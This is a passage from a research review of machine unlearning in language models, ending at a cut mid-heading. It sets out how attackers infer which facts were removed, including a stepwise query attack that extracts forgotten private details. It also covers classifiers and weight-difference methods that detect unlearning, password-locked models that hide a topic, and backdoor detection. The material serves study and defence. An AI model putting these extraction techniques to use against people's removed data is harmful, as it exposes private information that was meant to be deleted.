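Deepak and colleagues add another explanation. Gradient difference raises the loss on one question while trying to keep it unchanged on similar questions, which creates a sharp local "bump" in the loss. The removed question may still not have the highest loss. Suppose unlearning raises its loss from 1.0 to 1.6, while a decoy about an obscure fact has always had a loss of 2.4. Ranking by loss would pick the decoy, but the gradient measures how steeply the loss changes, and that is greatest around the removed question.

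To check this, they gave the attacker the original model as well and ranked the questions by how much the loss had risen. The success rate in the easier test rose from 0.198 to 0.493, which shows that the loss had changed most around many of the removed questions. They also measured the curvature of the loss, or how quickly its slope changes. Before unlearning, the loss was no more sharply curved around the target questions than around the decoys. Afterwards it was more sharply curved around the targets, by 0.24 standard deviations on average. This difference is real and in the expected direction, but much too small to explain a success rate of 99 percent.

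The adapter probably explains most of the rest. An adapted layer turns its input x into Wx + BAx, where W holds the frozen weights and A and B are the two small tables of adapter weights. If g is the gradient of the loss at the layer's output, the gradients are

for W: g xᵀ

for A: Bᵀg xᵀ

for B: g (Ax)ᵀ

The gradient for W is large for any question the model finds difficult. The gradients for A and B also depend on how well g and x line up with what the adapter has learned. Because this adapter was trained for hundreds of passes to suppress one question, that question should produce an unusually large gradient in the adapter. Dividing the adapter's gradient by the gradient for W removes the effect of general difficulty. The success rate was 0.792 with the adapter's gradient alone and 0.327 with only the gradient for the other weights.

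### Does stronger forgetting make a question easier to find?

Deepak and colleagues argue that forgetting trades off against staying hidden, which they compare to the Streisand effect. As evidence, they report the attack's margin, which is the percentage by which the removed question's score exceeds the best decoy's. The margin rose from about 5 percent to about 31 percent in models that unlearned for longer. It rose from about 7 percent to 134 percent when the developer removed 20 questions about the same person instead of one.

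But the attack's first choice was right in every one of these models, including those that had unlearned for the shortest time and often still gave the correct answer. One model, trained to forget that the invented author Evelyn Desmet came from Brussels, still answered "Brussels" after 600 passes and switched to "Montreal" only after 700. Another still described an author's genre as humour after 900. The trace of unlearning therefore appears before the model forgets. More unlearning makes the attacker more confident, but a developer could not avoid detection in this setting by unlearning less.

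### How far the result carries over

The 99 percent figure depends on the attacker distinguishing the adapter from the rest of the network. Developers often merge an adapter into the main weights before releasing a model, by calculating W + BA and publishing only the sum. An attacker who has only the merged weights can't compute the ratio, and would need the original weights to recover the adapter by subtraction. The nearest evidence for a merged model is the 0.327 for gradients outside the adapter, which is not much better than the 0.20 from guessing.

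Deepak and colleagues suggest that the attack would also work when a developer updates all the weights, because changing the adapter's size did not affect its success. They did not test this, and such a model has no separate adapter to form the ratio with.

The standard setting of 600 passes over one question is also an unusual amount of unlearning, and it makes it easy for the adapter to specialise. A company would be more likely to process many people's requests together. The test with 20 questions suggests that a larger forget set doesn't hide its contents any better, but all 20 were about the same author. Deleting 20 questions about 20 different people might make the adapter less specialised and weaken the signal.

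The attacker also knows that exactly one of the questions was removed. Some question always comes first in a ranking, so a high success rate doesn't show that the attack could recognise a model from which nothing was removed.

### When the text is enough

A newer attack has overturned the discouraging result for observers who see only text, at least for one family of methods. These methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), train the model to refuse questions about the forget set, so an observer can tell from the refusals what the developer removed. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* gives the example of a clinical assistant trained to suppress the link between a patient and HIV treatment. If the assistant refuses a question that combines the patient's name with that treatment, an observer can infer the link without the model ever stating it.

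The attacker has no list of suspect questions, only examples of questions that the developer did *not* remove. The attack, Targeted Active Search, works as follows:

1. Extract the names from these questions and turn the questions into templates, such as "Where was ___ born?"
2. Try a broad sample of names and templates, and score each answer by how closely it resembles a refusal.
3. For each name and each template, keep a running estimate of how promising it is, and spend most of the remaining queries on the combinations that look best.
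4. Ask the same set of questions about each of the leading names, and pick those that the model refuses most consistently.
5. Put the chosen names into all the templates and keep the questions that the model refuses.

The researchers tested this on three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, three unlearning methods and three sets of questions. When the developer had removed questions about one target, the attack identified that target in every run. For TOFU, it queried the model with 5,000 of the more than 800,000 possible combinations of names and templates. The attack recovered 86 to 95 percent of the forgotten questions on average, although an AI judge counted a question as recovered if the attack proposed one on the same topic. Between a third and two fifths of the questions it proposed were not in the forget set.

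Those false positives arise because refusals spread to related questions. A model that has learned to refuse questions about a contract between two companies may also refuse questions about other contracts involving one of them. On the set of questions about such pairs, trying every combination found the right pair in only 89 percent of runs, because neighbouring pairs also produced refusals. The adaptive search found the right pair more often with about a twentieth of the queries, because it kept retesting the leading candidates.

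Thoroughly erasing the answers did not stop the attack. With one unlearning method, the model's replies shared no words with the removed answers, but the attack still recovered 96 percent of the questions. That model would get a perfect score on a benchmark that checks only whether it can still answer them.

The attack works only if the forgotten person also appears in the retained questions, which is realistic when a developer removes someone's private details but keeps public ones. It would fail against the models in FUMA, which usually respond to a removed question with a plausible but false answer instead of a refusal.

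### Forgotten or never known

FUMA's decoys are questions that the model can still answer, so the attacker only has to tell forgotten facts from retained ones. Telling a forgotten fact from one the model never learned is harder, because the model's answers may be uncertain in both cases. SVELA, a shared task at the Italian evaluation campaign EVALITA 2026, tests this distinction. Entrants receive a model altered by an unknown unlearning procedure, along with questions in several languages about fictional people, and sort the questions into retained, forgotten and never used in training. In one part of the task they classify each person, and in the other each fact, since a developer may have removed only some facts about a person.

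Berta and Cerquitelli, in *Eraserhead at SVELA*, recorded the raw scores the model gives to every possible next token as it answers. They summarised these scores by their average, spread, extremes and entropy (a measure of how evenly the model distributes probability over the tokens), and trained a simple classifier on the summaries. They measured success by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three groups.

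| Task and model size | Official baseline | Berta and Cerquitelli |
|---|---|---|
| Each person, 1 billion parameters | 0.281 | 0.318 |
| Each person, 3 billion parameters | 0.286 | 0.328 |
| Each fact, 1 billion parameters | 0.265 | 0.288 |
| Each fact, 3 billion parameters | 0.271 | 0.284 |

These results are poor in absolute terms, since guessing at random among three equally common groups would score about 0.33. The baseline recognised retained facts very well but did badly on the other two groups. Berta and Cerquitelli improved on the baseline for those two groups, and did better when they could average over several questions about the same person.

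Someone with access to the weights might do better than someone with only output scores, as happened in FUMA. On the evidence so far, someone who can query only the unlearned model has a good chance of identifying a forgotten fact if the developer trained the model to refuse, but little chance if the model gives a fluent wrong answer.

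## Detecting that a language model has been unlearned

Deepak and colleagues' attack assumes that the developer removed one of the questions on a list. An observer may first want to know whether the developer removed anything. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* reports that outsiders can sometimes partly restore removed knowledge. An attacker could therefore use traces of unlearning to choose a target.

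### How RMU and NPO change a model

Most research on these traces concerns two methods, RMU and NPO. Both minimise a forget loss plus a multiple of a retain loss, but their forget losses act on different parts of the model.

RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, is the method that Li and colleagues published with the WMDP questions. It acts on the activations at one chosen layer. Write M(x) for the activations that a text x produces there and M_o(x) for those it produced in the original model. The developer picks a random direction v, keeps it fixed, and trains the model to minimise

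forget loss = average of ‖M(x) − c·v‖² over hazardous texts

retain loss = average of ‖M(x) − M_o(x)‖² over ordinary texts

where c sets how far to push. Suppose the layer had only two activations and c·v were (6, −3). A virology text that produces (1, 2) then has a forget loss of 5² + 5² = 50, and training moves its activations towards (6, −3). For a text about gardening, any movement away from the original values raises the retain loss. The later layers receive meaningless input whenever the subject is virology, which is why these models often answer hazardous questions with nonsense.

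The developer usually updates only a few layers, the chosen one and those just before it. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) notes that RMU can lower a model's score on the WMDP biology questions without greatly lowering its score on MMLU, a set of exam questions on general subjects.

NPO, or negative preference optimisation, acts on the model's output instead. Ordinary preference training shows a model a better and a worse answer to each question and raises the probability of the better one relative to the other. NPO treats each answer in the forget set as the worse one and supplies no better alternative. If r is the probability that the model now gives to that answer, divided by the probability that the original model gave to it, then

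forget loss = average of −(2/β) log σ(−β log r) = average of (2/β) log(1 + r^β)

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), and β sets how quickly the slope of the NPO loss shrinks as r falls. The slope with respect to log r is 2r^β/(1 + r^β). It starts at 1, when r is 1, and shrinks towards zero, whereas in gradient ascent it stays at 1. With a β of 0.1, the slope is down to 0.18 once the answer is ten billion times less likely. In an answer of 100 tokens, that takes a fall of only about 20 percent in the probability of each token.

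NPO changes the model more broadly than RMU, even though its updates shrink as the forgotten answers become less likely. Its loss depends on the model's output probabilities, so training can adjust every layer to reduce that loss. The forgotten answers also consist largely of ordinary words and phrases, and making those less likely affects answers on other subjects.

### Telling an unlearned model from its original

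*Unlearning Isn't Invisible* tested how well a simple classifier can detect these changes. The researchers used four open models with 7 to 34 billion parameters: Zephyr-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Yi-34B. They removed hazardous knowledge from each model, separately with RMU and NPO, then gave the same prompts to the original and unlearned versions and trained a small neural network to tell which version had produced an answer.

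The classifier received either the text of the answer, which another model converted into a list of numbers, or the final activations, the numbers from which a model calculates its next-token probabilities. The prompts were hazardous questions from WMDP, exam questions from MMLU, and everyday requests from UltraChat, a collection of chatbot conversations.

The text of a model's answers was a weak signal of RMU unlearning in the smallest model and a strong one in the largest. The table gives the percentage of answers that the text classifier assigned to the right version, where guessing would score 50%. The figures are from the benchmark site Wizwand, which lists them under *Unlearning Detection on WMDP* and *RMU Unlearning Detection on MMLU (test)*.

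| Model after RMU | Hazardous questions (WMDP) | General exam questions (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 90.6 | 53.7 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 93.2 | 78.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 95.1 | 76.9 |
| Yi-34B | 94.4 | 95.8 |

Unlearning can be detected in every model from its answers to hazardous questions, as expected, since those answers are often incoherent. The MMLU column is more surprising. On one question, both versions of Yi-34B correctly identify the spatial clustering algorithms in a list and give a reasonable explanation, so a person would see nothing wrong.

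NPO is much easier to detect. The text classifier was at least 99.7 percent accurate on hazardous questions for all four models. On Zephyr-7B, where RMU was nearly undetectable from answers to exam questions, the classifier detected NPO with 99 to 100 percent accuracy on every type of prompt, according to a published summary of the paper by Chen and colleagues. When the classifier used final activations instead of text, its accuracy on unrelated prompts was generally above 90 percent for RMU as well.

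The paper's headline figure of more than 90 percent accuracy on unrelated prompts depends on the unlearning method and the signal used for detection. An observer who sees only text can expect that accuracy for NPO. For RMU, only Yi-34B reached it, and only on exam questions. On everyday requests, accuracy for RMU was 87.5 percent with Yi-34B and 67.6 percent with LLaMA-3.1-8B.

Everyday requests are also the fairer test, because the classifier was trained on the other two types of prompt. Half of its training examples were answers to WMDP questions and half were answers to MMLU questions. When the researchers trained it on WMDP answers alone, its accuracy on LLaMA-3.1-8B was still 95.5 percent for hazardous questions but fell to 51.8 percent for exam questions and 55.2 percent for everyday requests. The classifier had presumably learned to recognise nonsense, which doesn't help when the answers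 make sense. It needed training on ordinary answers from an unlearned model to detect the subtler differences. A more elaborate classifier gained only about two percentage points on unrelated prompts, so the mix of training data mattered far more than the network's design.

A score of 67.6 percent understates the risk of detection because it applies to a single answer, and an observer can classify many answers and go with the majority result. If the errors were independent and equally common for both versions, 101 answers would identify the right version more than 99.9 percent of the time. At Zephyr-7B's 53.7 percent, about 1,000 answers would identify it 99 percent of the time. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since a classifier may consistently misread a particular model's style, and more answers would not correct that.

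Chen and colleagues conclude that unlearning is easier to detect in larger models, but the evidence is weak. The table has only four models, each from a different family, and Qwen2.5-14B scores slightly lower on exam questions than the smaller LLaMA. The difference between Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B could be due to size or to how strongly RMU affected each model. All four models are also small and old by current standards.

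### Where the trace is

To find the source of the signal, the researchers compared the activations of the two versions layer by layer. The steps for one layer are:

1. Record the activations for many answers to unrelated questions, and put them in a table with one row per answer.
2. Subtract the average of each column.
3. Apply singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the directions along which the rows vary most.
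4. Measure how far each answer lies along the first of these directions, and plot the results separately for the original and unlearned versions.

If the two plots are shifted apart, unlearning has left a visible trace in that layer. For NPO, the shift appears in the final layer. For RMU, the plots for the final layer overlap, but those for earlier layers do not. In Yi-34B, Chen and colleagues found the shift in the down-projection of layer 13, one of the weight tables that write a layer's results back into the model's running activations. The summary of their paper adds layers 14 and 15, and for a smaller model it lists the same kind of table in layer 7. RMU changes the weights in these tables, so the trace is strongest there.

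The classifier for RMU works on the final activations even though the first direction shows nothing there. The researchers attribute this to the signal reaching the final layer in a more complex form, which a neural network can detect but a single direction cannot. They support this with a supervised UMAP plot in which the two versions form separate groups. The plot is weak evidence by itself, because supervised UMAP is told which version produced each answer and uses those labels to separate the groups. The classifier's accuracy on prompts it had not seen is better evidence.

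An observer who has confirmed that a model is unlearned can then try to identify what was removed. Chen and colleagues show that statistics of the model's output, such as entropy, help determine whether a given question belongs to the forget set. Their accuracy was above 70 percent, well below what FUMA achieved with access to the weights.

### Models and topics the classifier has never seen

In these tests, the classifier was trained and tested on answers from the same pair of models. An observer who has only the unlearned model can't train on that pair. They would have to unlearn other models, train a classifier on those and hope that it transfers. Chen and colleagues report high accuracy when they train an activation classifier for RMU on one model and test it on another. LLaMA-3.1-8B seems to be an exception, because classifiers trained on it transferred poorly, perhaps because they had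 learned that model's quirks.

Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026), in *Seamless Deception*, ran a harder test, in which both the model and the topic were new to the classifier. They studied models that withhold information about a topic unless the prompt contains a password. They built these models by adapting unlearning methods, using questions about the topic as the forget set and the same questions with the password added as the retain set. They used three models of 7 to 12 billion parameters and five harmless topics, such as athletes and wars. The classifier read short stories unrelated to the hidden topic. It had trained only on stories from the other two models, which withheld information about the other four topics.

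Detection accuracy was consistently above 95 percent when the researchers had changed the model's weights by gradient ascent, refusal training, or DPO. These traces are therefore not limited to one model or subject.

However, the classifier may be recognising damage to the model. Models with altered weights wrote less fluently and repeated themselves more than models that were only instructed to hide the topic. Their stories contained an average of 228 different three-word sequences, compared with 314. Ten computer science students who had seen a few labelled examples could tell a DPO-trained model's stories from an honest model's 70 percent of the time. Ashok and colleagues point out that damage could also explain the earlier results of Chen and colleagues.

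That explanation is plausible for NPO, which makes models worse at unrelated tasks, but it fits RMU less well. Chen and colleagues measured the fluency of Yi-34B's answers by their perplexity under GPT-2, a separate language model. For unrelated questions, the original and unlearned versions had nearly the same distribution of scores, yet the text classifier was right 96 percent of the time on exam questions. The classifier must have detected something other than a loss of fluency, although this could still be a change in style that any fine-tuning would cause.

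A company that hosts its own model can avoid these traces by leaving the weights unchanged and adding a hidden instruction not to discuss the topic. This isn't unlearning, since the model still has the knowledge, but a user may find it hard to tell the difference. Detection averaged 63 percent for such models and was harder for larger ones. For Llama3-70B, GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-5, the classifier did no better than chance, even when it had trained on stories from the same model. If larger models are easier to detect, that applies only when the developer has changed their weights.

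### Reading the change in the weights

An observer who has a model's weights can look for signs of unlearning directly in them. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) do this in *Watch the Weights* with a method called WeightWatch, which needs no examples of what the developer removed but does need the weights of the original model, before unlearning.

The method relies on a simple property of a linear layer. Such a layer multiplies its input a by a table of weights, so fine-tuning changes its output by

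W_new a − W_base a = ΔW a, where ΔW = W_new − W_base

SVD breaks ΔW into a sum of simple parts, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, ordered by size. Each part responds to one pattern in the input, v, and pushes the output in one direction, u. If the developer trained the model to do one new thing, such as failing on virology, the largest parts should correspond to it. WeightWatch then works as follows:

1. Compute ΔW for two weight tables in each layer, and keep the 20 largest output directions from each.
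2. Run many ordinary conversations through the fine-tuned model. For each direction, record the lowest and highest cosine similarity between it and the activations of any token.
3. Flag a new conversation if any of its tokens falls outside the recorded range for any direction.

The third step has a known limit on false alarms. Suppose n − 1 ordinary conversations have set the range for one direction. The next ordinary conversation is as likely as any of the others to be the highest or the lowest of the n, so it has a 1/n chance of setting a new high and the same chance of setting a new low. With t directions, the chance that it causes a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. A typical 7-billion-parameter model has 32 layers, and the method excludes the last three, which leaves 29 × 40 = 1,160 directions. After 30,000 conversations, the limit is about 8 percent. The measured rates were much lower,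 probably because a conversation that is extreme in one direction tends to be extreme in several.

Zhong and Raghunathan tried the method on three published models. The first had unlearned the Harry Potter books. The second was a Zephyr model that had unlearned hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity through RMU. The third had gone through circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations when it starts to produce harmful content.

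| Model | Conversations about removed content flagged | False alarms, ordinary conversations | False alarms, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 91.00% | 1.79% | 0.72% |
| RMU | 36.21% | 0.74% | 0.72% |
| Circuit breaking | 95.42% | 0.90% | 0.91% |

The low figure for RMU is unexpected because RMU pushes all hazardous text towards one fixed direction, which ought to be among the largest parts of ΔW and easy to recognise. One possible reason is that many of the hazardous test questions did not trigger the change that RMU had trained into the model.

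These percentages measure something different from those of Chen and colleagues. WeightWatch flags the *conversations* with a fine-tuned model that touch on what the fine-tuning changed. The researchers also knew what each model had unlearned and removed that subject from the ordinary conversations before recording the ranges.

In a more realistic test, they left the conversations unfiltered and read the ones that produced the extremes. For the Harry Potter model, many of these were about Harry Potter. An observer with both sets of weights could therefore discover the removed subject without guessing it first, if some of the conversations mention it.

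Only someone with both versions of the model can do this. Many unlearned models start from an open model that anyone can download, but a developer who removes hazardous material before the first release never publishes the original. Zhong and Raghunathan also applied SVD to the fine-tuned weights alone, mainly to detect other kinds of hidden behaviour. That worked perfectly on some models and hardly better than chance on others. A developer could also hide the change by shuffling the order of the model's internal dimensions, which makes a direct subtraction meaningless. But the shuffling would be noticeable, because the weights would look very different from the base model's.

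### Traces of other narrow training

Unlearning trains a model on a narrow subject, and other kinds of narrow training leave traces too. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) tested 33 models fine-tuned from seven models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. None of the 33 had unlearned anything. Twenty had learned false facts from artificial documents, six had trained on bad advice, six had trained to hide a secret word in a game, and one had picked up a preference for cats from lists of numbers.

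The researchers ran 10,000 random web texts through each model and its original and recorded the activations in the middle layer for the first five tokens. They averaged the difference,

δ = average of (activations after fine-tuning − activations before)

and translated δ into the words the model associates with it. The texts had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, but between 20 and 80 percent of the top words did. A model that had learned false facts about baking produced words such as "Culinary". Adding δ to the activations while a model wrote about something else also made its text resemble the fine-tuning data.

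They then gave these clues to an AI agent based on GPT-5 and let it send five prompts to both versions of each model. The agent identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91 percent of the models. An agent without the clues did so for 39 percent, even with 50 prompts.

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. When every training example is about baking, the model can lower its loss by always favouring baking. To test this, they reset the activations along δ to their original values. The models got worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two of the three got better at predicting ordinary text. Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the trace, even at one unrelated document for every ten. With equal amounts of unrelated text and fine-tuning data, the agent could no longer identify the subject reliably, though some of the models also learned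 the false facts less well.

It is unclear how far this applies to unlearning. A forget set is usually narrow, which should leave a strong trace. But RMU and NPO also train on a retain set, which may dilute the trace as the unrelated text did. RMU also pushes activations towards a random direction, so the difference between the two versions could show clearly that the model had been changed without translating into any words about biology. A test on unlearned models would settle this and would be straightforward to run on the open models that Chen and colleagues used.

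### Unlearning or any fine-tuning?

Developers fine-tune models for many reasons, so a useful detector has to tell unlearning from, say, training a model to write legal summaries. The published false alarm rates mostly concern something else:

| Detector | What the observer needs | What the false alarm tests used |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, text | Answers from the model, and examples from other unlearned models | Answers from the unchanged original |
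| Chen and colleagues, activations | The same, plus final activations | The same |
| Ashok and colleagues | Stories from the model, and examples from other models | Stories from unchanged models |
| Zhong and Raghunathan | Weights of both versions | Ordinary conversations with the unlearned model |
| Minder and colleagues | Activations of both versions | No yes-or-no test, but models with ordinary chat training for comparison |

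A classifier that only has to separate unlearned models from untouched ones could score well by detecting any change to the original model. To test for this, one can fine-tune the same original model on harmless data, with a similar amount of training, and check whether the classifier labels the result as unlearned.

Methods that compare two versions of a model also detect changes other than unlearning. In most tests, WeightWatch flagged between 93 and 100 percent of the uses of backdoors, which are secret phrases that switch off a model's safety training. On popular chatbots, it identified the subjects their makers had emphasised in ordinary training. It found, for example, that Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 had learned to use a lot of emoji. A person or another model still has to read the flagged conversations and decide whether the developer added or removed something.

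Some evidence suggests that ordinary training would not trigger every detector. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace in models given only broad chat training, and a weak but partly detectable one in models adapted to a professional field. A detector based on their method might therefore clear a general-purpose chatbot but flag a medical one that had unlearned nothing.

Detectors can also raise false alarms on models they weren't trained on. Ashok and colleagues tried an older lie detector, which asks a model a fixed set of yes-or-no questions and looks for patterns typical of a model that has just lied. It had worked on GPT-3.5, but after they trained it on several other models, it flagged an unmodified Llama3-70B as hiding something.

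False alarms would matter most to someone searching through public models for one worth attacking. Zhong and Raghunathan counted more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of Llama-2 7B available for download in July 2025. If only 30 of them had unlearned something, a detector that wrongly flagged 5 percent of the rest would raise about 149 false alarms, the same problem the insurer has when it checks all its customers. A detector that responded to any kind of fine-tuning would flag nearly all 3,000 and be almost useless to the searcher.

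## What refusals, nonsense and gaps reveal about removed hazardous knowledge

Most chatbot users can only read the model's answers. They can't run a classifier on its activations or compare it with an earlier version. But if the developer has removed a whole subject, such as hazardous biology, odd answers may still show users roughly where that subject begins and ends.

### What a model that never knew would answer

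When asked about a removed domain, an unlearned model usually writes incoherent text, refuses, states that it doesn't know, or writes something fluent that is wrong or very general. Any of these responses reveals more the further it differs from the answer of a model that had never seen the subject.

In *LUNAR*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) made this comparison on a small scale. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B on questions about contracts between invented companies, removed some of the data with several methods, and also retrained the model without it. The table shows how each version answered a question about the date of a removed contract. The refusal score measures how closely a version's answers resemble a clear statement that it can't answer, with 1 being a perfect match.

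| Version | Answer about the removed contract | Refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | A wrong date in 2002 | 0.355 |
| Gradient ascent | A wrong date in 2007 | 0.353 |
| NPO | A wrong date in 2019 | 0.352 |
| DPO | "I'm not sure what you're asking" | 0.524 |
| LUNAR, their own method | A statement that it cannot determine the date | 0.677 |

The retrained model made up a date, presumably because it had learned from the other contracts what such a date looks like. Compared with that response, the invented dates after gradient ascent and NPO look natural, and LUNAR's polite answer stands out. Shen and colleagues count the invented dates as a flaw because a user can't tell them from real ones. They want an unlearned model both to imitate a retrained one and to state openly that it can't answer, but the retrained model in their own example didn't state that.

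The natural answer also depends on how the model usually responds. A larger and more recent model might decline to guess, in which case an invented date would be the unusual answer.

### Nonsense, and the harmless knowledge it covers

Incoherent text is the clearest sign that someone has interfered with a model, because a model that has merely read little about a subject can still write coherent sentences. Models unlearned with RMU typically produce such text. In *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024) measured the effect by letting Zephyr-7B answer the WMDP questions freely and computing the perplexity of its answers under a separate model, Llama 3.1 8B. The original version's answers had a perplexity of 6.0 and the RMU version's had 24.8, which means that Llama gave a typical token a probability of about 17 percent before unlearning and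 4 percent afterwards.

An observer could ask about one neighbouring topic after another and note where the writing breaks down. But the area they would map is much larger than the hazardous material. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, studied what they call knowledge holes. A hole is a valid question that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly, even though the forget set doesn't contain the answer. They tested the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had published, using two sets of questions:

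1. For adjacent knowledge, they took five keywords from each of 200 texts in the biology forget set, and a language model wrote a harmless question around each keyword.
2. For latent knowledge, they trained another language model by reinforcement learning to write varied, valid questions. It earned the highest reward when the unlearned model responded with gibberish.

GPT-4o mini then discarded invalid questions and any that the forget set could help answer. The researchers also thinned out similar latent questions, leaving 105 adjacent and 75 latent ones. A judge model scored the answers from 1 to 10, where 1 usually meant incomplete or unintelligible.

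| Questions | Average score, original | Average score, after RMU | Answers scoring 1 after RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent | 7.8 | 4.5 | 45.7% |
| Latent | 7.7 | 1.0 | 98.7% |

The damage barely showed on MMLU, a standard set of general exam questions, where the model's score fell from 58.5 to 57.4 percent. But the model could not give a coherent answer when asked how virology relates to other sciences such as medicine and biochemistry.

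The 98.7 percent figure shows that the failures are repeatable, but it is not a general failure rate, because the researchers kept only latent questions that had already produced gibberish during the search. The 45.7 percent figure is more informative because they did not choose the adjacent questions for their bad answers, although it applies only to questions built on words from the forget set.

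Nonsense therefore reveals the general subject but not which details the developer considered dangerous. The forget set itself only roughly matches the hazard. Ko and colleagues had to discard almost nine in ten of their adjacent questions, and they think this is because the forget set contains a lot of ordinary biomedical writing.

The automated search needs only the unlearned model's answers and a judge, but Ko and colleagues started it from questions that included keywords from the forget set. An outsider trying to find a removed domain would have to start without those keywords, and they didn't test whether the search would still find virology that way.

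Other methods leave holes too. The researchers unlearned a different set of harmful answers, on topics such as drugs and weapons, from another 7-billion-parameter model. The model got the lowest score on 75.2 percent of adjacent questions after gradient ascent with a term to protect other outputs, compared with 31.7 percent after NPO. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports preliminary evidence of similar holes in models that handle images as well as text. It also suggests, but does not test, that removing pictures of weapons could make a model worse at recognising tools or sports equipment.

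A developer could try to shrink the hole by training the model on the questions it now fails. Ko and colleagues tried this on a model unlearned with a variant of gradient ascent. The model's answers to adjacent questions recovered, but between 10 and 90 percent of its answers to the original harmful prompts became harmful again, depending on the training objective. Another search also found new holes.

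They then added the failed questions to the retain set and repeated the unlearning from the start, three times. The share of adjacent questions that received the lowest score went from 38.5 percent to 8.1, then 65.2, then 27.6. Whether an adjacent question gets a nonsense answer thus depends heavily on which examples happen to be in the retain set, so where the nonsense begins is an unreliable guide to what the developer meant to remove.

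### Refusals and admissions of ignorance

A refusal is easier to interpret than nonsense, because one line is enough to recognise it and the model often gives a reason. But for hazardous subjects, a refusal is weak evidence of unlearning, because ordinary safety training makes most chatbots refuse such questions. It shows which subjects the developer restricted, but not whether the model still has the knowledge. A refusal to discuss a named person or a routine commercial contract stands out much more.

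LUNAR produces its refusals by moving the activations for removed questions to a place where the model already gives a sensible answer. The developer collects reference prompts that the model declines to answer and computes, at one layer,

r = (average activations for the reference prompts) − (average activations for the forget set)

Training then shifts the activations of every removed question by r and leaves those of retained questions unchanged. Suppose the layer has two activations, which average (1, 2) for the forget set and (4, 0) for the reference prompts. Subtracting the first average from the second gives an r of (3, −2), so a removed question at (1.5, 2.5) should end up at (4.5, 0.5). RMU instead pushes activations towards a random direction.

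The answer depends on the choice of reference prompts. Harmful requests trigger the model's existing refusals, while questions about invented things, such as the capital of a nonexistent country, trigger an "I don't know" response. Shen and colleagues also pick the layer at which the answers least resemble a warning about danger or ethics, so that the model doesn't give a reason unrelated to the removal.

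This makes the answers more pleasant to read but may not hide the removal. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* examines whether LUNAR and other methods leave enough of a pattern in a model's answers for an attacker to discover the removed questions. The reference prompts need not be related to the forget set, so a developer could use the same style of refusal for unrelated removals. That would also give an observer a single pattern to look for.

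Answering "I don't know" hides a removal better if the model gives the same answer to other equally obscure questions. It fails when the question is too easy. Shen and colleagues used LUNAR to remove common knowledge from three models, using a collection with questions such as who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*. The models then declined clearly, and their answers shared no words with the correct ones. But a chatbot that can discuss English drama and can't name the author of *Romeo and Juliet* has an obvious gap. Similarly, if a model can explain most of a university microbiology textbook but answers "I don't know" about one fact in it, an expert would be suspicious, while a layperson might notice nothing.

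### Fluent answers by design

To avoid conspicuous nonsense, Gandikota and colleagues include seamlessness among the goals of unlearning, meaning that the model should still write fluently when asked about the removed concept. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise scores coherence separately from how much knowledge a method removes.

Their method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), trains the model to write about the removed concept as a novice would. It compares how likely each token is after an introduction that presents the writer as a novice with how likely it is after one that presents an expert. The new model should follow

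P_new(t) ∝ P(t) × [P(t | novice) / P(t | expert)]^η

where P(t) is the original probability of token t, and η sets how strongly to push. Suppose a sentence could continue with a technical term or a vague phrase:

| | Original | If a novice is writing | If an expert is writing | New probability, with η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical term | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| Vague phrase | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.86 |

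The vague phrase is now the more likely output. Gandikota and colleagues set η to 500, which changes the probabilities much more strongly than in this example. They also train the model to keep its behaviour on other subjects, and for smaller models they add a third objective that rewards fluent continuations. Without this third objective, Zephyr-7B's answers about hazardous biology had a perplexity of 29.8, worse than after RMU.

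| Model and version | Hazardous biology questions answered correctly | Perplexity of free answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 64.4% | 6.0 |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 30.5% | 24.8 |
| Zephyr-7B, ELM | 29.7% | 10.9 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct, original | 71.3% | 3.6 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct, RMU | 46.2% | 3.0 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct, ELM | 32.2% | 7.4 |
| Llama3-70B, original | 82.4% | 2.8 |
| Llama3-70B, ELM without the fluency objective | 32.1% | 4.3 |

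On Zephyr-7B, ELM removes about as much knowledge as RMU, and the resulting model writes far more readable text. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, RMU has lower perplexity than ELM but leaves much more of the knowledge in place. Low perplexity doesn't guarantee good writing, because a model that repeats one phrase is very easy to predict. None of the ELM versions in the table is as fluent as its original, although ELM matched the original's fluency when it removed knowledge of the Harry Potter books from another model.

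A fluent answer can also be implausible. Gandikota and colleagues asked the ELM version of Zephyr-7B a technical question about two families of viruses and vaccine development. It replied with a meaningless remark about one of them and added, "This sounds too dangerous to pursue". Another ELM model was asked which infection forms abscesses and can return after treatment, and it gave a rambling answer about herpes, self-help groups and debt.

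The fluency training helps explain these changes of subject. Gandikota and colleagues describe the ideal as a model that never encountered the concept, but they generate the training examples from a prompt that calls the concept harmful and suggests a more enjoyable topic. The model therefore learns to signal that the subject is forbidden. The researchers note that a developer could choose different wording, but a reader would be unlikely to mistake these answers for those of a model trained on less biology.

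### What a plausible false answer costs

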